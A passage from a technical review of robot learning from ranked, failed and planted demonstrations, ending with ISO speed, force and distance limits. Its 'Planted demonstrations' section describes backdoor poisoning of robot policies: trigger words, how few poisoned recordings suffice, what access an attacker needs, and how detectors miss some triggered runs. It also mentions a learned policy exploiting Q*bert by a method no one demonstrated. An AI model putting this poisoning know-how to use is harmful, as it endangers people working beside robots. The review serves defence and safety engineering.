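Suppose the worker records trips that pass the colleague at 10, 20 and 30 cm, and ranks wider trips higher. Let the reward be w times the distance in centimetres. With w = 0.1, the model gives the 30 cm trip a 73% chance of being ranked above the 20 cm trip. With w = 0.5, the chance is over 99%, so training increases w. The learned reward also scores 50 cm above 30 cm, although nobody demonstrated a 50 cm trip. However, a reward that rises until 40 cm and then falls fits the same three rankings. With the linear reward, the robot may carry the coffee on a long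 detour around the room.

T-REX learned to play video games from 12 recordings per game, made by partly trained programs, and beat the best recording in seven of eight games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, while the best recording scored 32. In Hero it scored nothing, while the best recording scored 13,235. Its highest score came in Q\*bert, where it found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, which none of the recordings contained. If a robot that will work beside a person earns a high score by a method nobody demonstrated, that is a reason to inspect the method before using the robot.

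T-REX can still work when the rankings contain some mistakes. With a simulated hopping robot, it worked with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Online workers who compared videos of the games made more mistakes than that in some games, getting between 63% and 88% of pairs right. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum, needs no human rankings. It clones the demonstrations, then runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action. It ranks the less noisy runs higher and passes the ranked runs to T-REX. From a single mediocre run of a simulated two-legged "cheetah", which scored 188, it learned a policy that averaged 973. In Pong, it scored below its demonstrators' average.

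D-REX works if noise makes behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that this may not hold in more complex settings, and that a fixed learned reward can mislead the robot in states that the demonstrations never reached. The assumption can fail in the coffee scene if the worker always passes the colleague at 5 cm, because the clone will do the same. Random movements can bring the cup at most 5 cm closer but can take it much further away. The noisier trips therefore keep a greater average distance, D-REX ranks them lower, and the robot may conclude that distance from the colleague is bad. Noise also makes the cup tilt, so the robot would learn correctly that spilling is bad. D-REX can therefore reinforce a consistent fault, such as passing too close, even when it corrects random ones.

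### Steering away from bad demonstrations

If somebody has already sorted the demonstrations into good and bad, the robot can learn from the contrast. Hoang and colleagues' method, ContraDICE, minimises

D(d ‖ d_good) − α · D(d ‖ d_bad).

Here d is how often the robot's policy visits each state and takes each action there, and d_good and d_bad are the same frequencies for the good and bad demonstrations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term keeps the robot close to the good demonstrations, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones with strength α. Hoang and colleagues prove that the problem stays convex if α is at most 1, so training has no false minima to get stuck in.

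For a single choice between routes, with α between 0 and 1, the best d is proportional to (d_good / d_bad^α)^(1/(1−α)). The table shows an example with α = 0.5.

| Route | Share of good trips | Share of bad trips | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 50% | 10% | 86% |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 14% |
| Close | 10% | 50% | 0.7% |

Cloning only the trips the worker sorted as good would leave a 10% chance of a close pass, because the worker included a few trips with close passes in that group. Contrasting these trips with the bad ones removes nearly all of that risk.

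In the 18 simulated tests, ContraDICE averaged 94.1 with the bad demonstrations and 78.8 without them. Two other methods that use bad demonstrations scored much lower. SafeDICE, an earlier method, averaged 19.5, and a simple extension of a classifier-based method averaged 9.2, so having bad demonstrations does not guarantee a good score. The "bad" demonstrations in the locomotion tests were random or mediocre runs, not dangerous ones, and the score measured task performance rather than harm.

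A program can also steer a finished policy away from failure without retraining it. *PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses only one label per run, success or failure. A network learns to predict that outcome while assigning an attention weight to every moment of the run, and the moments with high weights count as decisive. Moments that seemed irrelevant outnumbered decisive ones by more than ten to one. A small classifier learns to recognise decisive moments. As the diffusion policy refines each action chunk, the classifier nudges the chunk towards decisive moments associated with success and away from those associated with failure.

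The push away from failure has to be much stronger than the pull towards success. An action that decides success, such as the final grasp, is right at only one moment, so a constant pull towards it would disturb the rest of the task. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) illustrates the effect in a simpler setting, where a simulated agent had to pass through one of two gaps in a wall. A classifier trained on the agent's own successes and failures steered it towards the wider gap, and its success rate rose from 59% to 90%.

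Some failures are more useful than others. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) selects among failed demonstrations by comparing how a model distributes its attention over successes and failures. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) compares operators' corrections, which start from failures such as a missed grasp or a dropped block, with the same amount of extra ordinary demonstrations. It reports a benefit from the corrections in two block-handling tasks on a real robot.

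### Failures for the value estimate, successes for the policy

A recording of a crash can show a robot where the danger is, but not what to do there. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this difference. The robot must drive through a cluttered room to a goal, using a laser scanner and no planned route.

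The method uses recorded runs to learn two estimates and a policy. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. V(s) estimates what the better recorded actions in that state achieve. The method then trains the policy π to choose actions. The reward includes a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision, and a small amount at each step for progress towards the goal.

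Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ slightly discounts the future. It fits V to Q with a lopsided squared error that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so V leans towards the better actions. Both estimates learn from successful runs and collisions. The policy learns only from successful runs, by maximising

Σ exp( β [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] ) · log π(a | s).

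This is weighted behaviour cloning. An action that did better than usual for its state counts more, and β sets how strongly the weights depend on the estimated value.

Suppose some runs passed through a narrow gap and reached the goal, while others crashed in it. The crashes lower V inside the gap, which lowers Q for entering it. If Q − V for entering drops to −2, that action's weight with β = 1 is e⁻² ≈ 0.14. Starting a detour, with Q − V = 1, gets a weight of 2.7, about 20 times as much. The policy mostly learns the detour, even though it isn't trained on any of the crashes.

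The formula also shows why training the policy on both kinds of run is harmful. An exponential is always positive, so the policy imitates even the worst recorded action a little. Worse, the weight depends only on how an action compares with others in the same state. Just before an unavoidable crash, every recorded action leads to a collision, so Q and V are both low and their difference is close to zero. The weight is then about 1, and the policy imitates these actions as strongly as it imitates an average action from a successful run.

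Wang and colleagues trained on 200,000 recorded steps from one simulated room, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. The demonstrator was an existing navigation program. They limited collisions to 1.5% of the examples in each update of Q and V, or about 4 in a batch of 256, to keep the robot from becoming too timid. The table shows averages over three simulated rooms, with 50 trips per room in each of three trials.

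| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Collided in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on successes | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Value-weighted, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Value-weighted, both kinds mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Failures for value, successes for policy | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

The order of the results supports the idea. Separating the roles of successes and failures worked best, followed by discarding the failures, then mixing the data. But the improvement over using successes alone is 1.4 percentage points, or six or seven collisions in 450 trips, which is about as much as the results varied between trials. The mixed version presumably also trained its value estimates on collisions at their natural share of 10% instead of 1.5%, which may explain some of its poor performance.

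The trained policy also drove a wheeled robot and a four-legged one through real rooms where the other versions collided or got stuck, and it avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. Wang and colleagues report routes and videos for these trips but no success rates. A robot that hits something on a quarter of its trips through the hardest room needs other protection before it shares that room with people.

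### Tracing a failure back to its demonstrations

When a robot learns from hundreds of recordings, it helps to know which ones caused a fault in its behaviour. Data attribution estimates how the robot's behaviour would change if a particular demonstration had more or less weight in training. Researchers could measure this directly by removing each demonstration in turn and retraining, but that would take far too long, so they estimate it from the trained model's gradients.

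Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply this to whole demonstrations. They first let the trained robot attempt the task a number of times. A demonstration's score is then the average, over these attempts, of

(R/H) × Σ (influence of each demonstrated action on each action in the attempt),

where H is the number of steps and R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The influence is positive if more training on the demonstrated action would have made the robot's action more likely. Suppose, leaving out the factor 1/H, that a demonstration's influences add up to 2 in each of 10 failed attempts and to 0.5 in each of 15 successful ones. Its score is (15 × 0.5 − 10 × 2)/25 = −0.5, so removing it should help.

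Successful demonstrations can still be bad training data. In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. People slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations, and in the rest they picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which no camera could see, so that sliding stopped working. The trained robot always slid the bin and always failed. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and a robot trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Filters based on quality kept too many sliding demonstrations because the pick-up demonstrations varied more, which made them look worse.

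In a second task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, upwards if another book lay on top of it and sideways if not. In the demonstrations, sideways pulls were more common in front of a white background, and the robot had learned to rely on the background. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after CUPID removed the demonstrations responsible. Demo-SCORE, a filter that compares successful and failed attempts, seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

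However, in one simulated task, filtering out almost any demonstration made the robot worse. Filtering can still help large pretrained models, since the VLA π0 also improved when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned it on the selected demonstrations. *TUCO* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to choose which simulated demonstrations to add to real ones.

### When a success hides a near miss

CUPID scores an attempt by whether the robot completed the task. If the coffee arrives after passing under the colleague's chin, R is 1 and the demonstrations that led to that route get credit. Rare dangers may not show up in the tests. If the robot makes a dangerous movement on one trip in a hundred, there is a 78% chance that 25 test trips will contain none.

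Wang and colleagues' navigation data have the same gap. They sorted runs by outcome, so a run that passed within a centimetre of a table leg and reached the goal counts as a success. The policy may imitate this run, which also gets the full bonus in the value estimate. Collisions recorded nearby may lower its weight, but a near miss in a spot with no recorded collisions gets no penalty.

A single label for a whole trip can also mislabel its good parts. If the worker takes a careful wide route and then spills the coffee while putting it down, the trip counts as a failure, and a method that avoids failures may teach the robot to avoid the wide route too. PPGuide reduces this problem by searching for the decisive moments, but its choice of moments is a guess.

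Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs correctly labelled good and bad demonstrations, which may not be available. The worker in the coffee scene is poorly placed to label them, because they were watching the cup and a careless worker doesn't know what they overlooked. The colleague knows whether a trip felt too close, so someone should ask them after each recording, as a separate question from whether the coffee arrived. The program can also compute the smallest distance between cup and person on each trip and count the trip as a failure if that distance is below a chosen limit, however well the trip ended. In the video-game tests, T-REX's developers discarded pairs on which the workers' votes tied or were mostly "Not Sure". A workshop could likewise leave doubtful trips out of both the good and bad sets.

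### Planted demonstrations

None of these labels can be trusted if the person supplying the demonstration wants to cause harm. Adding harmful examples to training data is called data poisoning. The most worrying form is a backdoor, which makes the policy behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a word in the instruction or an object in view. According to the overview in *TMT* (2026), such attacks on VLAs can make the robot fail at its task, pursue another goal, or perform a single unwanted action, such as opening the gripper too early.

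Very few planted recordings can be enough to create a backdoor. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, fine-tuned a small open-source VLA to move a toy brick on a real arm. With three poisoned recordings added to 320 clean ones, the robot never completed the task when the instruction contained the trigger word, and locked into a fixed position instead. Without the trigger, it succeeded about half the time, as it did when trained without poisoned data, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the change.

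A single poisoned recording reduced success on instructions with the trigger to 6.7%. Part of that drop came from the unfamiliar trigger word, which alone lowered the clean model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%. The study covers only one task, one robot and one trigger, and a robot that freezes is a fairly mild outcome. Other studies aimed to give the attacker more control over the robot. *AttackVLA* (2025) presents a common benchmark for attacks on VLAs and includes a backdoor that makes simulated and physical robots carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker.

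*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest combination of control and concealment among these studies. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attacker's chosen behaviour succeeded in 86.4% of simulated runs with the trigger, and the model still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks.

The share of poisoned data is a poor measure of how much access an attacker needs. Huang and colleagues' method also changes how the model trains, so an attacker would have to control the training or supply the finished model. That is realistic if a workshop downloads a fine-tuned policy from a stranger, but much less so if it trains its own. *State Backdoor* (2026) assumes an attacker with less access, who can alter the fine-tuning data but knows nothing about the model or the training process. This attacker must still be able to change the arm's starting position later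 to trigger the backdoor.

Bühler and Schutera's scenario requires only that someone contribute to a shared dataset and that someone later use the trigger word. Contributing is easy with community datasets, since nobody vouches for the contributors' intentions. One such dataset held about 22,900 recordings, so poisoning 1% of it would take about 230. An attacker might need fewer, because research on language models found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough regardless of model size. Whether this applies to robots is an open question.

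A worker who records every demonstration in their own workshop keeps planted ones out of the new recordings, but the pretrained model could still have learned from planted data. The need for a trigger is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because the colleague may set it off by accident if it is an everyday word or object.

### Demonstrations supplied at run time

Some newer policies can imitate demonstrations given to them during use, without further training, much as a language model follows examples in a prompt. *JEDI* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) compresses each demonstration into a short code, so that the robot can draw on many at once. If the policy has been suitably trained, the demonstrations can be videos of a human hand. The worker could film one trip with the coffee, and the robot would try to follow it straight away.

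To measure how closely the policy follows demonstrations, Liang and colleagues gave it no instruction, only a demonstration of a different goal from the usual one in the same scene. It reached the demonstrated goal in 74.9% of runs, compared with 34.1% for a version trained without their method. A teacher wants this from such a robot, but Liang and colleagues state that the policy will also follow wrong or harmful demonstrations, and that a higher rate of following gives whoever supplies them more control over the robot.

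An explicit instruction offers some protection. When the instruction specified the order of two objects and the demonstrations showed the opposite order, the robot followed the instruction in 78.8% of runs. Where the instruction left something unspecified, the robot followed the demonstrations. For example, "Bring the coffee" doesn't specify how close the cup may come to a person's face.

JEDI also selects which stored demonstrations to use, favoring those that predict the others well. This helps it ignore irrelevant recordings, but only works as intended if most of the stored demonstrations show the intended task. Someone who adds enough harmful recordings can cause JEDI to select those instead.

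Unlike poisoning the training data, this requires neither access to training nor a hidden trigger, and it takes effect on the next trip. It is also easier to undo, because deleting the recording removes its influence, whereas a policy trained on a planted demonstration keeps the fault until someone retrains or repairs it.

### Defences

Bühler and Schutera argue that open-source robotics should treat the origin of data as a primary concern. For a workshop, this means recording who made each demonstration, when and on which robot, and listing the demonstrations used to train each policy. If a contributor turns out to be untrustworthy, the workshop can remove their demonstrations and retrain. Liang and colleagues call for control over who can add demonstrations at run time. Requiring a second person to approve each demonstration would also catch some honest mistakes, but neither rule stops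 two trusted people who both mean harm or both overlook the same problem.

Automatic checks can search new recordings for close passes, sudden speed, an open gripper in an odd place, or a movement that doesn't match its instruction. Nobody yet knows how few poisoned recordings an auditor could still find in a large, varied collection. Tracing failures with CUPID is unlikely to help, because the trigger probably never appears in the test runs, so there is no failure to trace.

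TMT looks for the trigger's effect while the robot works. It learns what the policy's internal signals look like during trusted runs, then raises an alarm if a new observation produces unusual signals or unusual changes in the signals from one layer of the network to the next. It requires no knowledge of the trigger or the original training. On tasks it had not seen, it detected 100%, 83.4% and 73.6% of triggered runs for three kinds of attack, with false alarms in 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of normal runs. It therefore missed more than a quarter of triggered runs for the third attack. With the false alarm rate for the second, a robot that makes 40 trips a day would stop unnecessarily three or four times a day.

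TMT chooses which layers of the network to watch after it has detected and confirmed one triggered run, so the rest of the detector has to catch that first run alone. *TMT* also describes a repair that trains a copy of the policy to act the same way with the trigger present as without it. This restored success on triggered runs to between 92% and 96% and changed normal performance by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, the repair needs observations that contain the trigger, so someone has to find the trigger first.

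Because each of these defences can fail, the robot also needs limits that no demonstration can change. Limits learned from the same recordings can fail too. SECURE, for example, treats every state in a task demonstration as safe, so a planted swing towards the colleague's face would corrupt its safety filter along with the policy. The limits also need to cover the gripper, because a backdoor that opens it can drop hot coffee into someone's lap without moving the arm. A separate program could keep the gripper closed unless a sensor confirms that the cup is resting on the table or that someone is holding it.

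## Speed, force and distance limits that do not depend on learning

Industrial robots can have protections that work regardless of what software plans their movements. A planted demonstration can change where a policy moves the arm, but it cannot change the position of a laser scanner or the strength of the arm's brakes. One such protection, speed and separation monitoring, slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before they touch. Another, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure.

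### Keeping a distance

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement where a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and a surrounding warning field. The robot moves at full speed while both are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field.

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop in time. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, has a formula for this, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives as

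S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) has values for a small arm working near someone's hand. The person moves at up to 0.8 m/s and the robot at up to 0.3 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15. C is 8 cm, and the two error allowances are 2 cm each. If the robot brakes evenly, then

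- S_h = 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) = 18.4 cm
- S_r = 0.3 × 0.08 = 2.4 cm
- S_s = 0.3 × 0.15 / 2 ≈ 2.3 cm

and the total is about 35 cm. More than half of this comes from the person's movement, so the assumed human speed matters a great deal. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). At 2 m/s, the distance grows to 63 cm.

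A full cup also increases the distance. The arm in this example brakes at 2 m/s². If it can brake at only 1 m/s² without spilling the coffee, it needs 49 cm instead of 35.

The same calculation can set a speed limit for any distance S, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). For even braking at a rate a, the highest safe speed towards the person is

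v_max = √( v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C) ) − aT_r − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed, T_r is the reaction time, and C now includes all the allowances, 12 cm in this case. The arm may approach at 0.52 m/s from 50 cm away and at 0.13 m/s from 25 cm, and it must have stopped by 18 cm. Under this rule, the robot can't put the cup into a moving hand, but it can stop and let the colleague take it.

Engineers can also build the limit into a hand-written control barrier function, which needs no examples of what people find too close. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this by predicting how close the person and the robot would get while the robot brakes.

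A separation distance that was right at installation may not stay right. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that heat, wear, heavier loads and dirt on a sensor all change the values used to calculate it. In its example, the robot reacts 60 milliseconds later, its braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², and the allowance for sensor error grows by 10 cm. The required distance rises from about 1.90 m to 2.86 m, mostly because of the weaker braking. A person standing 2 m away, previously just outside the limit, would now be 86 cm inside it.

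### Limiting contact by body region

Contact limits restrict both force and pressure, because a narrow edge concentrates the same force on less skin. They also differ between a brief blow, after which the body part can move away, and clamping, such as when a hand is caught between the gripper and the table.

For a brief blow, an engineer can turn a force limit into a speed limit. If a body region has stiffness k and can tolerate a force F_max, it can absorb an energy of F_max² / 2k. The robot's speed must then satisfy

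v ≤ F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h.

Here m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. A stiff region such as the forehead compresses less, so the force rises faster and the speed limit is lower than for a softer region with the same force limit.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the energy of a two-armed factory robot with published limits. At the reduced speed the robot uses near people, the faster arm's energy was at most 0.295 joules.

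| Body region | Energy limit | Robot's energy as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 20% |
| Chest | 1.60 J | 18% |

Energy grows with the square of speed, and a face tolerates less than a quarter as much energy as a hand, so a robot that could hit a face must move at about half the speed. Kim and colleagues considered contact with the face unlikely because the robot's tools work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, below a standing person's head, but a seated person's face can be at about that height. Kim and colleagues calculate that slowing to 43% of normal speed near people, instead of 70%, would also meet the limit for the face.

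Workplaces usually run a robot at one constant speed that is safe for the worst possible contact, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. If the robot could hit a person's face at any point in a task, it runs the whole task at a speed that is safe for faces.

A filter can instead cap the energy of each movement. In *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a robot learned to pick small objects out of a person's palm by trial and error in simulation, not from demonstrations. On the real robot, a filter scaled down any movement above 0.30 joules. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the contact force stayed below 10 N, well under the study's 50 N limit. Mulkana and colleagues calculated the energy using a moving mass of 0.93 kg, which gives a top speed of 0.8 m/s. But 0.93 kg is about the mass of the gripper alone, so the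 true energy at that speed is probably higher.

The filter reduced precision because it suppressed small corrections near the target. Only half of the 30 test reaches ended within 1 cm of the target, and some participants moved their hands to help. All the real handovers used the filter, so they don't show how gentle the policy would have been without it.

### Learned collaboration inside a fixed layer

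Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly*, built an early system that combined learned prediction with a fixed safety controller. A robot arm held a container while a person put 12 blocks into holes on four of its sides. A small neural network, trained on demonstrations from two people, predicted which block the person was reaching for, and the robot turned the matching side towards them. The safety controller checked every movement using the index

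φ = d_min² − D² − λ · (rate of change of D),

where D is the distance between robot and person, d_min is 35 cm, and λ sets how early the controller reacts to a shrinking distance. If the next value of φ would be above zero, the controller replaces the movement with the closest one that keeps φ at or below zero. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the two are 40 cm apart. At rest, φ = 0.1225 − 0.16 = −0.0375. If the gap is closing at 0.5 m/s, φ is +0.0125, so the controller intervenes before the person is within 35 cm.

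Five people, including the two who had supplied the demonstrations, finished in 66.3 seconds on average, compared with 77.8 seconds when they directed the robot themselves. Liu and colleagues reported no collisions but did not measure how much time the safety controller added.

Even this fixed layer assumed that people would insert blocks with the right hand. The right hand and forearm were exempt from the 35 cm rule because the task requires them to be close to the robot. When someone reached out with the left hand, the robot moved the container away, so it would do this each time a left-handed worker tried to insert a block.

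Kim and colleagues used a similar design on a working production line. Their robot inserted and soldered cables in electric motors, using policies trained on less than 20 minutes of demonstrations per task. A conventional program ran the steps in order. A 3D laser sensor monitored the surroundings, and the robot slowed to 70% of its speed when someone came near the table and stopped when they reached into the work area. In just over five hours without a fence, it made 108 motors, and 322 of 324 cable operations succeeded.

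Kim and colleagues recorded the production of ten motors with workers nearby, then replayed the data under different safety rules to estimate how much each rule reduced speed.

| Rule | Added production time |
|---|---|
| Slow down near the table, stop in the work area | 9% |
| Stop whenever anything comes within 20 cm of the table | 23% |
| Stop at a distance that depends on each arm segment's speed | 11% |

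The 11% figure is probably too low. The calculation assumes that the robot stops in 0.01 seconds over 5 mm. At constant deceleration, that means braking from 1 m/s at about ten times the acceleration of gravity. With a stopping time of 0.15 seconds and a hand moving at 2 m/s, the protective distance would be at least 28 cm longer, so the robot would stop more often.

This monitor also depends on learning, because it uses a neural network to determine which parts of the space are occupied. Kim and colleagues describe it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

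Safety slowdowns can waste much more time when a person keeps moving around the robot. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm sort items into four boxes while an operator worked around it. When the robot picked boxes at random, it averaged 60% of its normal speed. They trained a network to predict how much the safety system would slow the robot for each choice of box. When the robot chose the box with the least predicted slowdown, it reached 74% of normal speed, and the time per item fell from 24.7 to 18.6 seconds. If the network predicts badly, the robot loses time, but the safety system still limits its speed.

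### The rules for robots that learn

In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the finished application, including the workpiece and the task program. Part 2 incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, with the method for calculating separation distance as a requirement and the contact limits in an informative annex.

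Neither part has a clause on machine learning, but Part 2 requires the integrator, the company that installs the robot, to assess the whole application. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) found that the list of tasks to consider had grown from 10 to 22 and now includes software integration and changes to the application. A learned policy therefore seems to count as part of the task program, and retraining it seems to count as a change that someone has to assess.

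The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, addresses learning more directly. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. An independent body must assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function. This requirement could apply to a monitor like Kim and colleagues', but not to a policy that only inserts cables. It's less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before installation.

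The regulation also applies the manufacturer's duties to anyone who modifies a machine after its sale in a way the manufacturer did not plan, if the change creates a risk that calls for new protective measures. A workshop that teaches its robot to carry hot coffee past people could take on these duties.

Humanoid robots fit these rules poorly. ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover the hazards of robots that move on mobile platforms, and ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that work on standards lagged behind the technology. The basic difficulty is that a fixed arm can cut its power and brake, whereas a humanoid that cuts its power may fall on someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that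 stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. The paper therefore bases its separation distance on the worst stop measured, and does not call that distance certified. Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 cm to the distance needed for a person walking towards the robot.

### Hazards within the limits

A robot can obey every speed and force limit and still hand someone a knife blade-first. It can tip hot coffee over a person without touching them, or hand over the wrong part, which then fails in the finished product. ISO 10218-2 takes the workpiece into account but explicitly excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids.

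Stopping can also cause harm, because an arm that brakes hard to protect a person's hand may spill coffee on it. Often the best remedy is to change the object instead of the policy. A lid on the cup or a sheath on the blade protects the person however badly the robot has learned its task.

Sensors can miss people. Kim and colleagues' robot stops when more than 0.1% of the stop zone is occupied, which means at least nine of the zone's 8,910 cubes, each with 5 cm sides. A flat hand fills roughly nine cubes, so the robot might not stop until the wrist or forearm enters the zone too. Lowering the threshold would detect the hand sooner but cause more false alarms.

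False alarms give people a reason to bypass safety devices. Kim and colleagues rejected a simpler monitor partly because it raised so many false alarms in their cluttered workspace. In 2006, the federation of German accident insurers estimated that people had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. A safety rule that adds 23% to production time would strongly tempt people to bypass it too.

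### Is a fixed outer layer enough?

One view is that certification only needs to cover the outer layer, which limits speed, force and distance. If these limits hold whatever the policy commands, a workshop can retrain the robot without having the policy certified again.

The practical case for this view is strong, because testing alone can't show that a learned policy is as reliable as safety engineers expect. PL e, the highest performance level for safety controls, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 3,400 years for one robot. Five hours without one, as in the motor factory, can't rule out a dangerous failure every two hours. Engineers can certify a simple safety circuit because they can analyse how its components fail, but nobody can yet analyse a large neural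 network that way.

The opposing view is that the policy itself needs assurance, because speed, force and distance limits don't cover everything that can hurt someone. This is clearly true for a humanoid whose learned balancing determines how it stops, and for an arm that must keep a blade pointing away from people. For a fixed arm that carries harmless parts, the limits seem to be enough to prevent injuries from impact and crushing. Designers should therefore ask which injuries only the policy prevents, and either prevent those injuries with something simpler or test the policy specifically for them. Kim and colleagues moved in this direction by using learning only for separate steps they could check, partly because an end-to-end policy would have been hard to validate.

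### What injury records show

Published injury records contain little information about collaborative robots. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched severe injury reports submitted to the US workplace safety regulator and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. These figures cover all kinds of robots and leave out minor injuries, such as bruises from a slow collaborative arm.

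No public report appears to trace an injury to behaviour that a robot learned from demonstrations. The closest case is Xu and colleagues' 16-person study, in which hands were bumped but nobody was hurt. The lack of reported injuries is only weak evidence of safety, since few such robots work beside people yet and accident reports rarely explain how a robot's movement was programmed. To trace an injury to a learned policy, investigators would need a log of which version of the policy was running and what it commanded just before the accident.
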